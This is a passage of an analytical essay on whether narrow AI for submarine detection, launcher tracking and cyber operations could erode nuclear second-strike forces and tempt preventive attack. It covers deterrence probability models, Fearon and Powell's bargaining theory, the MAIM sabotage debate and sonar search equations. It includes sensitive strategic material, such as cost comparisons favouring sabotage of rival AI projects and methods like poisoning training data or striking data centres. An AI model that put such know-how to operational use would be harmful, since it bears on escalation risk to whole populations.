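# Narrow AI, Nuclear Second-Strike Forces and the Incentive for Preventive Attack

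## What lets a nuclear state strike back after an attack?

Nuclear deterrence depends largely on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. A state is very hard to invade or coerce if its weapons would survive a surprise attack, because the retaliation would outweigh any gain. Even a large arsenal gives much weaker protection if an enemy could destroy it before launch.

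Over the past decade, analysts have asked whether better sensors and software could remove that guarantee. Artificial intelligence (AI) might help pick out a submarine's sound from the noise of the sea, spot a missile truck in satellite images, or break into the networks that carry launch orders. A state that feared a rival was building such a system might consider preventive action, meaning sabotage or force used now to stop the rival gaining a capability later. How reasonable that fear is depends first on how nuclear forces survive an attack.

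### Hardening, concealment and numbers

A counterforce attack targets an opponent's nuclear forces and their command system rather than its cities. In *The New Era of Counterforce*, the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press (2017) argue that technology is making such attacks feasible again. Their short Belfer Center summary of that work, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, lists hardening, concealment and redundancy as the methods planners have used to protect their forces.

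Hardening means putting a missile in a reinforced underground silo, so that only a very close hit will destroy it. Even hobbyists can find silos in commercial satellite images, so the missile is safe only if the attacker's warheads tend to miss, as they once did. In 1985 a warhead from an American submarine-launched missile had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo. By 2017, Lieber and Press put the chance at about 90 percent. If an attacker fired one warhead at each of 200 silos, about 182 would survive at the 1985 odds and about 20 at the 2017 odds. A second warhead for each silo would reduce that to about two, if its chance of success didn't depend on why the first one failed. These results come from unclassified models, and a real strike could be less successful for many reasons, but the change is large enough that few would now want to rely on hardening alone.

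Concealment protects weapons by keeping the attacker from knowing where they are. The main examples are the SSBN, a nuclear-powered submarine that carries nuclear-armed ballistic missiles, and the mobile launcher, a vehicle that carries, raises and fires a ballistic missile and survives by moving and hiding. Both are soft targets that a nuclear warhead can wreck without landing very near. AI matters most for these forces because the attacker has plenty of explosive power but is short of information about where to aim it.

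The simplest method is redundancy, which means having so many weapons in so many places that some are bound to survive. How the weapons are spread matters a good deal. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, the annual count by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), point out that a single incoming missile with several independently aimed warheads can destroy the missiles in up to ten silos. If each of those silo missiles also carries several warheads, one incoming missile can destroy a great many weapons, and leaders in a crisis come under pressure to fire before they lose them. A submarine concentrates weapons even more, carrying dozens of warheads in one hull, so an enemy that finds it could destroy them all at once.

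Silo missiles have one other escape, which is to leave before the attack lands; that practice, launch on warning, brings dangers of its own.

### How eight states base their weapons

Each nuclear state combines these methods differently. The figures below are estimates for early 2026 and exclude warheads awaiting dismantlement. Most come from Kristensen and Korda, but the split between Russia's silo-based and mobile land-based missiles comes from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian nuclear forces, 2026* (2026).

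| State | Usable warheads | Missile submarines | Land-based missile launchers | Main means of surviving an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3,700 | 14, of which 12 have missiles assigned | 400 in silos | Submarines |
| Russia | 4,400 | 13, about 2 of them in overhaul | 126 in silos and 198 mobile, all intercontinental | Mobile launchers and submarines |
| China | 620 | 6 | 343 in silos and 132 mobile, all intercontinental; 300 mobile of intermediate range, about a third nuclear | Mobile launchers, backed by submarines |
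| Britain | 225 | 4, one always at sea | None | Submarines only |
| France | 290 | 4, one of them in overhaul | None | Submarines, with 50 aircraft |
| India | 190 | 4 launched, perhaps 3 operational | 88 | Land-based missiles, with 48 aircraft |
| Pakistan | 170 | None | 126 | Land-based missiles, with 36 aircraft |
| North Korea | About 60 | No operational missiles | Total unknown; over 100 for one medium-range type | Land-based missiles |

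Israel, the ninth nuclear state, probably has around 90 warheads but has never acknowledged them. Estimates of its forces are less certain than those for the other eight states. Kristensen and Korda do not divide the Indian, Pakistani and North Korean launchers into mobile and fixed, so those states cannot be ranked as exactly as Russia or China.

Britain relies entirely on submarines for its nuclear force, and normally has only one at sea, with about 40 warheads on board. France assigns 240 of its 290 warheads to submarines. The United States also has silos and bombers, but submarines carry about 970 of its 1,770 deployed warheads, and an enemy who wanted to escape American retaliation would have to deal with the submarines above all.

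Russia and China rely more on land-based missiles. *The Standstill Conundrum*, a 2021 essay in the *Texas National Security Review*, gives three reasons: both are land powers with less of a naval tradition, Russia has enormous forests to hide in, and it is simpler to send a launch order to a truck than to a submerged submarine. About three-fifths of Russia's nuclear-armed intercontinental missiles are mobile. An independent tally, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *Current status*, gives the same number of mobile launchers, 198, but somewhat different totals for silos. Russia also has about 704 warheads deployed on submarines, so an attacker would have to search for trucks on land and submarines at sea at the same time, which are quite different problems.

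China's ability to strike back is harder to judge. It has built 320 silos for a new type of solid-fuelled missile, but the Pentagon estimates that it has loaded only a little over 100 of them. In *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) can reproduce the Pentagon's estimate of more than 600 Chinese warheads only by assigning up to 160 warheads to the new silos. They also think that nearly all of China's warheads are stored away from the launchers, with perhaps 34 deployed at any time. Pakistan also keeps its warheads apart from its missiles, and India mostly does. For such states, the number of launchers overstates the force that would survive a surprise attack in peacetime, because a surviving launcher is useless without a warhead. The same force would be much harder to destroy in a crisis, once the warheads had been handed out and the vehicles dispersed.

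Secrecy is also growing. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. The data exchanges that let outsiders check figures on those forces had already stopped.

### Why an attacker needs almost everything

Even a small nuclear retaliation can be unbearable. One Russian submarine of the newer Borei class carries 16 missiles with about four warheads each, or about 64 in all. An attacker that destroyed every other Russian nuclear weapon but missed that submarine could still lose dozens of cities. The attacker therefore needs to know its chance of destroying all, or very nearly all, of the targets.

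That chance falls quickly as targets multiply. Suppose there are N hidden targets, and the attacker finds each with probability p, independently of the others. The probability of finding every one is p multiplied by itself N times:

P(all found) = p^N

With 10 submarines and p = 0.95, the attacker has a 60 percent chance of destroying all of them and a 40 percent chance of missing at least one. With 100 mobile launchers and p = 0.99, the chance of destroying all of them is only 37 percent. The attacker would miss just one launcher on average, but at least one would still be more likely than not to survive and be able to strike back.

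By the same formula, an attacker needs p of about 0.99 for a 90 percent chance of finding all 10 submarines, and about 0.999, or one miss in a thousand, for the same chance of finding all 100 launchers. At p = 0.99, the chance of finding all of China's 132 mobile intercontinental launchers would be about 27 percent, and all of Russia's 198 about 14 percent. Britain has only one submarine on patrol, so the survival of its force at sea depends on how well that boat hides. An attacker with a 95 percent chance of finding it has a 95 percent chance of finding the whole force.

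The attacker must also destroy the launchers it finds. If it has a 0.99 chance of finding each of 100 launchers and a 0.95 chance of destroying each one it finds, its chance of destroying any given launcher is about 0.94. Its chance of destroying all 100 is that figure raised to the hundredth power, which is roughly 0.002, or 1 in 500. All the locations must also be correct at the same moment. A launcher found yesterday may have moved since, and after the first explosion the surviving crews will know that they are at war.

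All this makes a disarming attack look close to hopeless, partly because the formula assumes that each search succeeds or fails independently of the others. That assumption is reasonable if one launcher escapes because of cloud and another because of an alert driver, but it is poor if one advance in sensing would expose all the launchers.

A hypothetical case shows how much shared causes can matter. An attacker has a new system of satellites and software that has an even chance of working, and nobody can be sure before a war whether it does. If it works, it finds each of 100 launchers with probability 0.999. If the defender has learned to fool it, that probability falls to 0.9. The average for any one launcher is just under 0.95, and putting that average into the simple formula gives about a 0.6 percent chance of finding all 100. The correct answer is about 45 percent, nearly all of it from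 the half of cases in which the system works. In the other half, the attacker misses about ten launchers and faces retaliation. Shared causes make both total success and wholesale failure more likely than the simple formula implies.

Few leaders would stake their country on an attack with a 45 percent chance of success, but a 45 percent chance of losing everything is still appalling for the defender.

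*The Standstill Conundrum* argues that networks of many kinds of sensors, with AI to sift the data, could expose both mobile missiles and submarines. The United States, Russia, China, Britain and France could then all lose their secure retaliatory forces at about the same time, some 20 or 25 years after 2021. The argument that one advance could expose many weapons at once is strong for launchers of one kind, because similar trucks have similar weaknesses. It is weaker for land and sea forces together. Light and radar, which reveal trucks, hardly penetrate seawater, and the essay's case against submarines relies on hoped-for progress in quantum sensors that were only then leaving the laboratory. A state with both mobile launchers and submarines therefore has some protection against losing both to a single breakthrough. Britain and France, which have no mobile launchers, lack this protection,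 as do Pakistan and North Korea, which have no working submarine force.

### Disarming an opponent and limiting damage

A counterforce attack can serve two purposes, and people who argue about whether counterforce "works" often have different ones in mind. A disarming strike is meant to leave the victim unable to retaliate to any serious extent. In damage limitation, the attacker expects retaliation whatever happens and destroys what it can to make the retaliation smaller.

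A strike meant to limit damage may use the same weapons and sensors as a disarming strike, but it is judged by a different standard. Suppose an attack destroyed 80 percent of China's 132 mobile intercontinental launchers. About 26 would remain, so it would fail completely as a disarming strike. But it would also have removed more than 100 missiles, and a government that was sure those missiles were about to be launched might well think the attack worthwhile. The Belfer Center brief claims this as one of the benefits of American counterforce, which could protect American forces, allies and the homeland if deterrence fails. The brief concedes that building such forces may also set off arms races and push opponents into dangerous ways of deploying their weapons.

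An 80 percent capability is thus no reason to attack outside a crisis. Attacking becomes tempting in a severe crisis, when leaders believe that an enemy attack is imminent and consider striking first, which is called preemption. A defender will know this, and will also know that the rival's capability may rise to 95 percent in a few years. It cannot reliably measure the figure, because the rival keeps its sensors secret.

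A threat to part of a nuclear force matters most when the force is small, because few weapons would survive. If Russia lost 90 percent of its 324 intercontinental missiles, it would still have about 32, many of them with several warheads, as well as its submarines. The same loss among China's mobile launchers would leave 13. Some of those might fail to launch, some might lose contact with their commanders, and missile defences might stop a few more. With enough losses, the retaliation would be small enough that an opponent could imagine accepting it. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American research group, describes China's strategy as one of "assured retaliation", with forces at a low level of alert. A state that plans to absorb an attack before retaliating has to take all of these possible losses into account.

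A large arsenal does not remove the worry, however. Russia has about 4,400 usable warheads, far more than the few dozen interceptors of the American homeland defence system could stop. Yet the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reports that Russian leaders have long believed American missile defence is a real future risk to the credibility of their country's retaliation. Even if this belief is exaggerated, it is evidence that governments react to how a technology might develop and to the combined effect of several partial threats.

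So far, nuclear states worried about their ability to strike back have mostly responded by building up their forces, so alarm does not necessarily lead to attack. Kristensen and Korda consider the wish to keep a secure second strike, against rivals' improving offences and defences, perhaps the most important motive for nuclear modernisation in all nine states. China's new silos, submarines and warning satellites are at least consistent with that motive.

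### Where narrow AI comes in

Narrow AI is AI built or adapted for one task, such as classifying sonar signals, as opposed to a general-purpose system that can write, program and plan. The word "adapted" matters, since engineers may start from a general-purpose model and train it for a single military job. Nuclear states already use AI around their own forces, and Kristensen and Korda assume that it mainly does supporting work there, such as predicting when equipment needs maintenance or running training simulators. The threat to a second strike comes from AI in an opponent's hands, and three applications are at issue:

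- In strategic antisubmarine warfare, meaning the effort to find, follow and if ordered destroy an opponent's SSBNs, AI could sort faint signs of a submarine from the background noise of the ocean.
- On land, AI could search radar and other satellite images for mobile launchers and help to keep track of them as they move.
- In cyber operations, AI could help attackers break into an opponent's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the warning sensors, links, people and procedures through which it directs its nuclear forces, so that missiles which had survived an attack might never receive the order to fire.

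## When does a state gain by acting before a rival's capability works?

Software that could find another country's submarines or missile trucks takes years to build, and in that time the threatened country can wait, change its own forces, or try to wreck the project. Fighting destroys things that both sides value, so there is nearly always a settlement that both would prefer. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why sensible leaders sometimes fail to reach one.

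Part of the answer is that each side has private information about its strength and resolve, and a motive to misrepresent it. The rest is mostly the commitment problem. No authority stands above states to enforce their bargains, so they cannot bind themselves to keep a bargain after circumstances change. Fearon traces preventive war to this problem. A rising state can offer generous terms today, but it cannot bind itself not to use its future strength to demand better ones. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies both causes to advanced AI and gives more weight to the commitment problem.

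### How large a shift makes war rational

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, works out how big the change in power has to be. Two states share the benefits of a territory, worth 1 each year. A war gives the whole territory to the winner but destroys a fraction d of its value for good. The rising state's chance of winning goes up by Δ next year and then stays there. If both states care enough about the future, the declining state is sure to prefer war now when

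Δ(1 − d) > d

Suppose the declining state has a 60 percent chance of winning a war today but only a 30 percent chance from next year, and war destroys a fifth of the value in dispute. Fighting now is worth 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 a year to the declining state. If it waits, the rising state can demand what it would then expect from war, 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, which leaves the declining state 0.44. So the declining state attacks. Both states would do better under a permanent split of 0.55 to the declining state and 0.45 to the rising one, since the rising state can expect only 0.32 a year from fighting now. The rising state would agree to that split today but break the agreement next year, when it could expect 0.56 from war. If the shift in the odds were only 20 points, waiting would leave the declining state 0.52, and it would do better to keep the peace.

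The required shift rises steeply with the share of the value that war destroys, from 11 points for a tenth to 25 points for a fifth. If war destroys half or more, no shift is large enough. All-out war between two states that can both retaliate with nuclear weapons is surely in that range, which helps to explain why preventive nuclear war is so hard to justify on these terms. A capability that threatened the second strike would reduce the losses from war for only one side. Powell's formula does not cover that case because it assumes the same fixed d for both sides, but it does help show why the threatened side fears that its rival will one day be able to fight without losing much.

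The speed of a shift in power matters as well as its size. In the general form of Powell's argument, bargaining fails when the shift in a single period exceeds the surplus that the two sides save by not fighting, so a gradual shift is less likely to lead to war. But *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power* (2015) extends the model to shifts that play out over many periods and finds that slow, persistent ones can also cause war, sometimes after a delay.

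A counterforce attacker needs to find almost every launcher, so a modest technical gain can produce a large strategic one. Powell analyses a similar jump in territorial disputes, where yielding a mountain pass or a river line suddenly improves the other side's chances in a war. States can bargain over a series of concessions that each have a small effect, but fighting can follow if a concession would raise the other side's probability of winning by at least d/(1 − d), where d is the share of the disputed benefits that fighting would destroy.

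Powell adds a motive that does not depend on a shift in power. Deterring a rival indefinitely costs money, and a state may prefer fighting one war to paying forever. President Eisenhower worried about this in 1953, while the Soviet nuclear force was still small. In a letter to Secretary of State John Foster Dulles, he wrote that if the United States had to keep its lead indefinitely, "the cost would either drive us to war" or bring some form of dictatorship. He seems to have believed that deterrence would work and doubted only that the country could afford it.

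### When nobody is sure that the shift is coming

These models treat the shift in power as something both sides can foresee and neither can prevent. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, object that most large and rapid shifts result from a government's decision to invest in weapons. Whether war follows then depends on how well its rival can observe that investment. If the rival can see it perfectly, the threat of attack deters the investment and peace holds. If the investment can stay hidden, the government may be tempted to build in secret and present its rival with finished weapons. The rival knows this and may strike without conclusive evidence of a weapons program.

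Innocent states are therefore at risk too. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, a commentary on the article, notes that Debs and Monteiro use the example of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which was fought over a nuclear programme that did not exist. The commentary is more reassuring about China, because acquiring nuclear weapons is among the easiest ways for a country to shift the balance of power suddenly, and China did that long ago. But a working method of disarming nuclear forces would be another way to shift the balance suddenly, and the countries best placed to develop one already have nuclear weapons.

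Suspicion need not lead to an attack. *Hedging for Better Bets* models a declining state that cannot tell whether a rising one is hostile. If the declining state adopts limited containment, short of war, a hostile rising state gains less by pretending to be friendly. Cooperation is then better evidence of good intentions, and in the model this evidence is enough to prevent war even when the power shift is large. Preventive war remains rational only if the declining state already knows that the two sides' goals are incompatible. American, Russian and Chinese planners may well believe that their countries' goals are incompatible, so the result is less reassuring than it might be.

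### Prevention, preemption and the choice of target

Powell shows that preemption and prevention follow nearly the same arithmetic. Suppose attacking first raises a state's chance of winning by f, being attacked lowers it by f, and war destroys a fraction d of what the two sides are dividing. If 2f(1 − d) > d, then under any peaceful division at least one side gains by striking first. A state that keeps negotiating gives its opponent the chance to strike first, and so shifts power against itself.

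In practice, prevention and preemption differ in how much time a government has to act. A government worried about a capability five years off can build decoys, negotiate or spy, while one that expects missiles within the hour can do little except fire or wait. An AI system that finds launchers could create a motive for prevention while the rival is developing it, and a motive for preemption in every crisis after it works.

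What the state attacks matters as much as when. It might corrupt the training data for a sonar classifier, put malware into a contractor's network, or cut the cable that links a line of seabed sensors. These acts damage a project or its equipment, and the victim may not be certain that anyone attacked it. But the victim could easily take a strike on submarines, missile bases or command posts for the opening of a nuclear war. A preventive strike on the rival's nuclear forces would also have to disarm the rival, and a country that fears for its own deterrent is unlikely to be able to do that. Against a nuclear-armed rival, preventive action therefore mainly means sabotaging the project, and perhaps the sensors that supply its data.

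### The temptation to use a temporary lead

The country building the capability has its own incentives, which change once the system works. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) points out that the models of Fearon and Powell predict patience from rising states, since time is on their side, and treats Germany and Japan in the Second World War as cases that do not fit this prediction. The builder of a detection system is a rising state only until the system works. After that, its lead shrinks as its rival disperses launchers, learns to fool the sensors and perhaps copies the software. The builder is then in the position of Powell's temporarily strong state, which uses force to lock in gains while it can.

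In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) suggest that the first country to have artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most kinds of work, might attack before its rivals catch up. Import AI, a newsletter, reports a similar result from a study by the research organisation RAND, which found that preventive attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages. The newsletter takes this to mean that the leading country has a strong motive to attack.

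A state would need a very strong motive to launch a nuclear attack. If an attempt to disarm the rival has a 45 percent chance of success, as in the hypothetical satellite system of the previous section, attacking could beat doing nothing only if victory were worth more than about 1.2 times the loss from retaliation. At a 90 percent chance, victory would need to be worth only a ninth of that loss, but a ninth of the loss of dozens of cities is still enormous. Coercion is a more plausible use of the lead. Goldstein and Salib describe a country that could threaten a nuclear strike without fear of reprisal and dictate terms to others. The threatened state has to count possible coercion among its losses, even if it thinks an attack is unlikely.

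### Waiting, adapting or sabotaging

A small calculation shows how these considerations combine. It is purely illustrative, and the numbers are not estimates of anything. Let q be the chance that the rival's project will work, and L the threatened state's loss if it does. The state has three options:

- Waiting costs qL on average.
- Adapting costs A + (1 − a)qL, where A is the price of changing its forces and a is the share of the danger that the changes remove.
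- Sabotage costs C + rW + (1 − s)qL, where C is the price of the operation, s the share of the danger it removes, r the chance that it escalates into war, and W the cost of that war.

In this example, L and W are both 1,000, so escalation is exactly as bad as the outcome the state fears. Adapting costs 5 and removes 40 percent of the danger. Sabotage costs 1 and removes 50 percent, but it has a 5 percent chance of causing escalation.

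| Chance that the project works (q) | Wait | Adapt | Sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 50 | 35 | 76 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 65 | 101 |
| 0.5 | 500 | 305 | 301 |
| 0.9 | 900 | 545 | 501 |

At q = 0.1, adapting is by far the best option and sabotage is slightly worse than doing nothing. Sabotage and adapting are equally good at q = 0.46, and sabotage is slightly better at q = 0.5. Sabotage costs less to carry out than adapting and removes more of the danger, but the risk of escalation adds 50 to its cost whether or not the rival's project would have worked.

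The result is sensitive to the risk of escalation. If that risk is 10 percent instead of 5, sabotage is better than adapting only when the project is at least 96 percent likely to work. If the risk is slightly higher than 10 percent, sabotage is never better. If sabotage could remove 90 percent of the danger, it would be the better choice once the project was about 9 percent likely to work.

Adapting can also be dangerous. Goldstein and Salib expect that a state that feared for its arsenal might give more people the authority to launch, or install a "dead hand" that fires automatically, and that either step would raise the risk of an accidental launch. If an adaptation carried a 5 percent chance of accidental nuclear war, the expected loss from the adaptation itself would rise from 5 to 55 in the example. At q = 0.1, the total expected loss from adapting would then be 115, and waiting would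 be the best of the three options.

A state can also both adapt and sabotage. If sabotage halves whatever danger remains after adapting, the expected loss from doing both is 206 at q = 0.5, well below that of either alone. Adapting makes sabotage less valuable because it leaves less danger to remove, but in this example sabotage is still worth adding once q passes 0.17. A state that is protecting its submarines may therefore still attack the software.

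The calculation and the theory behind it point to five conditions that favour preventive action:

1. The expected shift in power is large and sudden. A small loss is not worth a risk of war, and a slow one leaves time to respond.
2. The threatened state can see the project well enough to believe in it. Information can also make restraint pay. Suppose q = 0.5 really means that the project is equally likely to be a weak one, with q = 0.1, or a strong one, with q = 0.9. A state that finds out which before choosing between adapting and sabotage pays 283 on average, against 301 if it has to choose blind. It loses that benefit if the target becomes much harder to reach in the meantime.
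3. There is a target within reach whose loss would set the rival back seriously. Copied files and dispersed teams lower s.
4. The alternatives are poor. Sabotage loses much of its appeal if quieter submarines or better decoys would remove the danger at a bearable price.
5. The risk of escalation is tolerable, which depends on how the victim would read the attack and on what it could do in reply.

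Meeting one condition can make another harder to meet. A project with one large, well-known site is easy to see and hit, but an attack on it is also hard to deny.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known application of this reasoning to AI concerns general systems. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that the major powers may soon deter one another from racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly every intellectual task. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction (MAD). Under MAIM, a state that saw a rival making a bid for dominance would sabotage the project, and because every state expected this, none would make the bid. The methods range from covert sabotage through open cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centres as a last resort. Hendrycks,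 Schmidt and Wang deny advocating attacks and say they are describing a dynamic that may soon exist.

The paper treats nuclear deterrence as one of the things a rival could lose. It discusses a "transparent ocean" in which submarines cannot hide, the tracking of mobile launchers, and better missile defence. In a later essay, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) warn that a state with sole control of superintelligence might undermine nuclear deterrence altogether. But they think the ability to invent new weapons faster than anybody else matters more than any particular weapon. On that view, a state that sabotaged a rival's submarine-finding system would remove only a small part of the danger, because the system is just one product of that ability.

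Peter Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that the comparison with MAD holds. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, while AI improves in small steps, none of which is an obvious moment to start a conflict. A government may not know who sabotaged its project. Nuclear retaliation is very likely to succeed, but a cyberattack may fail, and the owner of a wrecked data centre can rebuild it or train its models elsewhere. They also point out that the threat may not be credible. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so a Chinese government planning to disable an American AI project would have to consider that it might start a nuclear war, and it might prefer to risk American dominance.

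Goldstein and Salib also question the premise that the winner of an AI race would dominate other countries. Perhaps no country will ever get far enough ahead to do so, a rival could steal the leading model, and nuclear states could probably harden their forces enough to keep a credible second strike. If nuclear deterrence survives, they argue, the winner will not rule the world, and the loser will still be able to defend its own territory. Much of the case for sabotaging a general AI project therefore depends on whether AI can expose submarines and launchers or disable their command systems.

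Hendrycks and Khoja reply that their critics wrongly judge MAIM by the standard of MAD, which depends on retaliation. MAIM involves attacking a project before it succeeds, which they compare with American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They call this preemption, but it is prevention unless the danger is imminent. They argue that the saboteur does not need to be identifiable, because the risk of losing the project deters its owner whoever carries out the attack. They also propose a red line at the "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human involvement. They say most projections allow months or years between that point and superintelligence, which would give rivals time to act. They add that deterrence can work without exact thresholds. For example, no rival has brought down the American power grid by cyberattack, although nobody knows exactly how destructive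 an attack would have to be to provoke a nuclear response.

The reply deals well with the objections about attribution and retaliation, but its power grid example gives MAIM less support than intended. If the fear of nuclear war protects the American grid from foreign hackers, it may also protect American data centres, and then the threat of sabotage is weak against the countries it is supposed to restrain. Iskander Rehman and colleagues, whose work Wildeford and Delaney drew on, object that a state loses its project whether it halts or suffers sabotage, so it has little reason to halt. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat still makes racing slower and more expensive, and that a state which ignores repeated warnings reveals its intentions. That is a reasonable defence of sabotage as a way to slow a race, but it is a more modest claim than stable deterrence.

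Other critics look at how the balance might change. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that security at AI projects would have to be strong enough to keep out terrorists and criminals, yet weak enough for foreign governments to watch and sabotage the work. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if defences improve and covert methods stop working, states will have only the threat of missile strikes, which it calls "a dangerously unstable situation". AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* focuses on whether rivals could judge one another's progress at all.

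Everyone in this debate is guessing how the attacked state would respond. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, recommends that the United States run an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes Stokes's view that cyberattacks on such a project "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". Wildeford and Delaney fear that such attacks might provoke it. In the illustrative calculation, the difference between a 5 and a 10 percent chance of escalation determined whether the state gained by attacking, and nobody can measure that chance to within five percentage points.

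Some analysts favor adapting over preventive action. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience in place of threats to attack. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to prepare to withstand whatever advanced AI brings, including adversaries' new military capabilities, without relying on winning the AI race or slowing it down.

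The balance differs again for a narrow military project. A sonar classifier cannot design its own successor, so the red line that Hendrycks and Khoja propose would never apply to it. It threatens one kind of weapon, so the owner of that weapon knows what to adapt. The danger is also easier to understand than superintelligence. An admiral who doubts every forecast about AGI will still understand the threat from a rival that can track the fleet's missile submarines.

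## How are missile submarines hunted, and which steps does AI improve?

An attacker that wants to destroy an SSBN at sea has to find it and then keep its position up to date until the order to fire. The usual hunter is an SSN, a nuclear-powered attack submarine. It listens with passive sonar, an array of underwater microphones (hydrophones) that gives off no sound and so does not reveal the hunter. The hunt has six steps:

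1. Search: bringing a sensor within range of a submarine whose position is unknown.
2. Detection: deciding whether a faint signal is present in the noise.
3. Classification: working out what made the sound.
4. Localisation: turning the signal into a position.
5. Tracking: joining successive positions into a course.
6. Trailing: keeping a hunter close to the submarine for days or weeks.

AI helps most with the steps that depend on interpreting sensor readings, mainly detection, classification and tracking. It helps less with search and trailing, which are limited by speed, distance and fuel.

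### Search

A hunter that can detect a submarine 10 km away on either side sweeps a path 20 km wide. If w is the sweep width, v the hunter's speed and t the time, the hunter covers an area of wvt. Against a stationary target it can go up and down the search area like a lawnmower, and it is certain to find the target once wvt equals the whole area, A. A moving submarine may wander into a strip that the hunter has already covered. The standard model therefore treats the search as random:

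P = 1 − exp(−wvt/A)

By the time the hunter has swept an area equal to A, its chance of success is only 63 percent. Reaching 95 percent takes three times as long, and 99 percent takes 4.6 times as long.

In *Undersea nuclear forces*, Stefanick (2025) applies this model to an American campaign against either Russia or China. Ten SSNs look for five SSBNs in 3 million square kilometres of sea, about the size of the waters where each country's SSBNs probably patrol. Each SSBN keeps to its own region of 600,000 square kilometres, and two SSNs search each region at 10 km an hour. One SSN sweeps 20 km × 10 km/h = 200 square kilometres an hour, so two sweep 9,600 a day. If the SSBNs stayed still, the search would take 600,000 ÷ 9,600, or about 63, days. If they move, the formula gives 187 days for a 95 percent chance of finding any one of them, which Stefanick rounds to about 180. The chance of having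 found all five is only about 10 percent after 60 days, and rises to 0.95^5, or 77 percent, after 187 days.

Most of the assumptions favour the hunters. Their sonar never misses a submarine within 10 km and never reports one that isn't there, they know the boundaries of each patrol region, and nobody interferes with them. The campaign occupies ten SSNs for half a year. The US Navy had 50 in 2022, so searching for Russian and Chinese SSBNs at the same time would take two-fifths of its SSNs.

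Assuming that the hunters start with no idea where in its region each SSBN is can overstate how long they need to find it. Suppose a seabed sensor detects an SSBN passing through a strait and an SSN arrives 12 hours later. At 10 km an hour, the SSBN can have travelled at most 120 km, so it is within an area of about 45,000 square kilometres, less than a tenth of one of those patrol regions. That area quadruples in the next 12 hours, so the detection soon becomes less useful. But halving the search area A saves as much time as doubling the detection range, so software that predicted patrols from old tracks and intelligence reports could shorten a search without any improvement in sonar.

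### Detection

Weinberg and van der Merwe (2025), in *Passive Sonar Sensor Placement for Undersea Surveillance*, use the standard equation for passive sonar:

SE = SL − TL − NL + DI − DT

Every term is in decibels, a logarithmic scale on which an increase of 3 decibels roughly doubles the power of a sound, 6 roughly quadruples it and 10 multiplies it by ten.

- SE, the signal excess, is the margin by which the signal exceeds what the sonar needs. The sonar reports a contact when SE is above zero.
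- SL, the source level, is the strength of the sound that the submarine gives off.
- TL, the transmission loss, is the weakening of the sound on its way to the sonar.
- NL, the noise level, covers waves, shipping, animals and everything else in the background.
- DI, the directivity index, measures how well the array rejects noise from other directions.
- DT, the detection threshold, is the signal-to-noise ratio needed for a chosen chance of detection at a chosen rate of false alarms.

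For example, with invented values of 120 for the source level, 60 for the noise level, 15 for the directivity index and −5 for the threshold, the signal excess is 80 − TL. The negative threshold means the sonar can detect a signal weaker than the noise by averaging over time. If the sound spreads equally in all directions (spherical spreading), the loss is 20 log₁₀ of the distance in metres. The loss reaches 80 at 10 km, which is the detection range.

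The submarine's design and speed determine SL, and the ocean determines TL and NL. AI can lower DT, and it may also improve how an array combines its hydrophones' signals, which has the same effect as raising DI. But for a given false-alarm rate, no detector can do better than one that compares the exact probability of the data with and without a submarine. Conventional processing is already close to that limit where the noise is simple, so a neural network can improve detection more where the noise is complicated, as it is near busy shipping lanes.

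A false alarm is a report that a target is present when it is not. The hunter can always catch fainter signals by lowering the threshold, but random noise will then cross it more often. Mosalli, Blouin and Aghdam (2026), in *Underwater Barrier Sensing Under a Network False-Alarm Budget*, give an approximation for one common kind of detector:

DT ≈ 10 log₁₀ λ − 5 log₁₀ (τW)

Here λ is the number of standard deviations a reading must rise above the average noise before the detector reports it, τ is the listening time, and W is the range of frequencies. Noise alone sets off the detector once in a hundred readings when λ is 2.33 and once in a million when λ is 4.75. The higher value raises the threshold by 3 decibels, which shortens the detection range by about 30 percent under spherical spreading. Stefanick estimates that searching a large, noisy area involves thousands or millions of decisions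 every hour about whether to report a reading. At a million an hour, the lower threshold would produce 10,000 false alarms an hour and the higher one would produce one, so the hunter has to accept the shorter range.

False contacts also lengthen the search. If an SSN meets f of them per hour of searching and spends h hours investigating each, the search takes 1 + fh times as long. One false contact every ten hours, with five hours spent on each, would extend the search from 187 days to 280. A classifier that dismissed such contacts in minutes would save nearly all of the added time, even with no increase in detection range.

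Now suppose that AI improved detection by 6 decibels, which is as good as listening 16 times as long. Under spherical spreading the range doubles. In shallow water, where the surface and the seabed confine the sound, the loss may be closer to 10 log₁₀ of the distance (cylindrical spreading), and then the range quadruples. Ten SSNs searching for five SSBNs as before would get these results:

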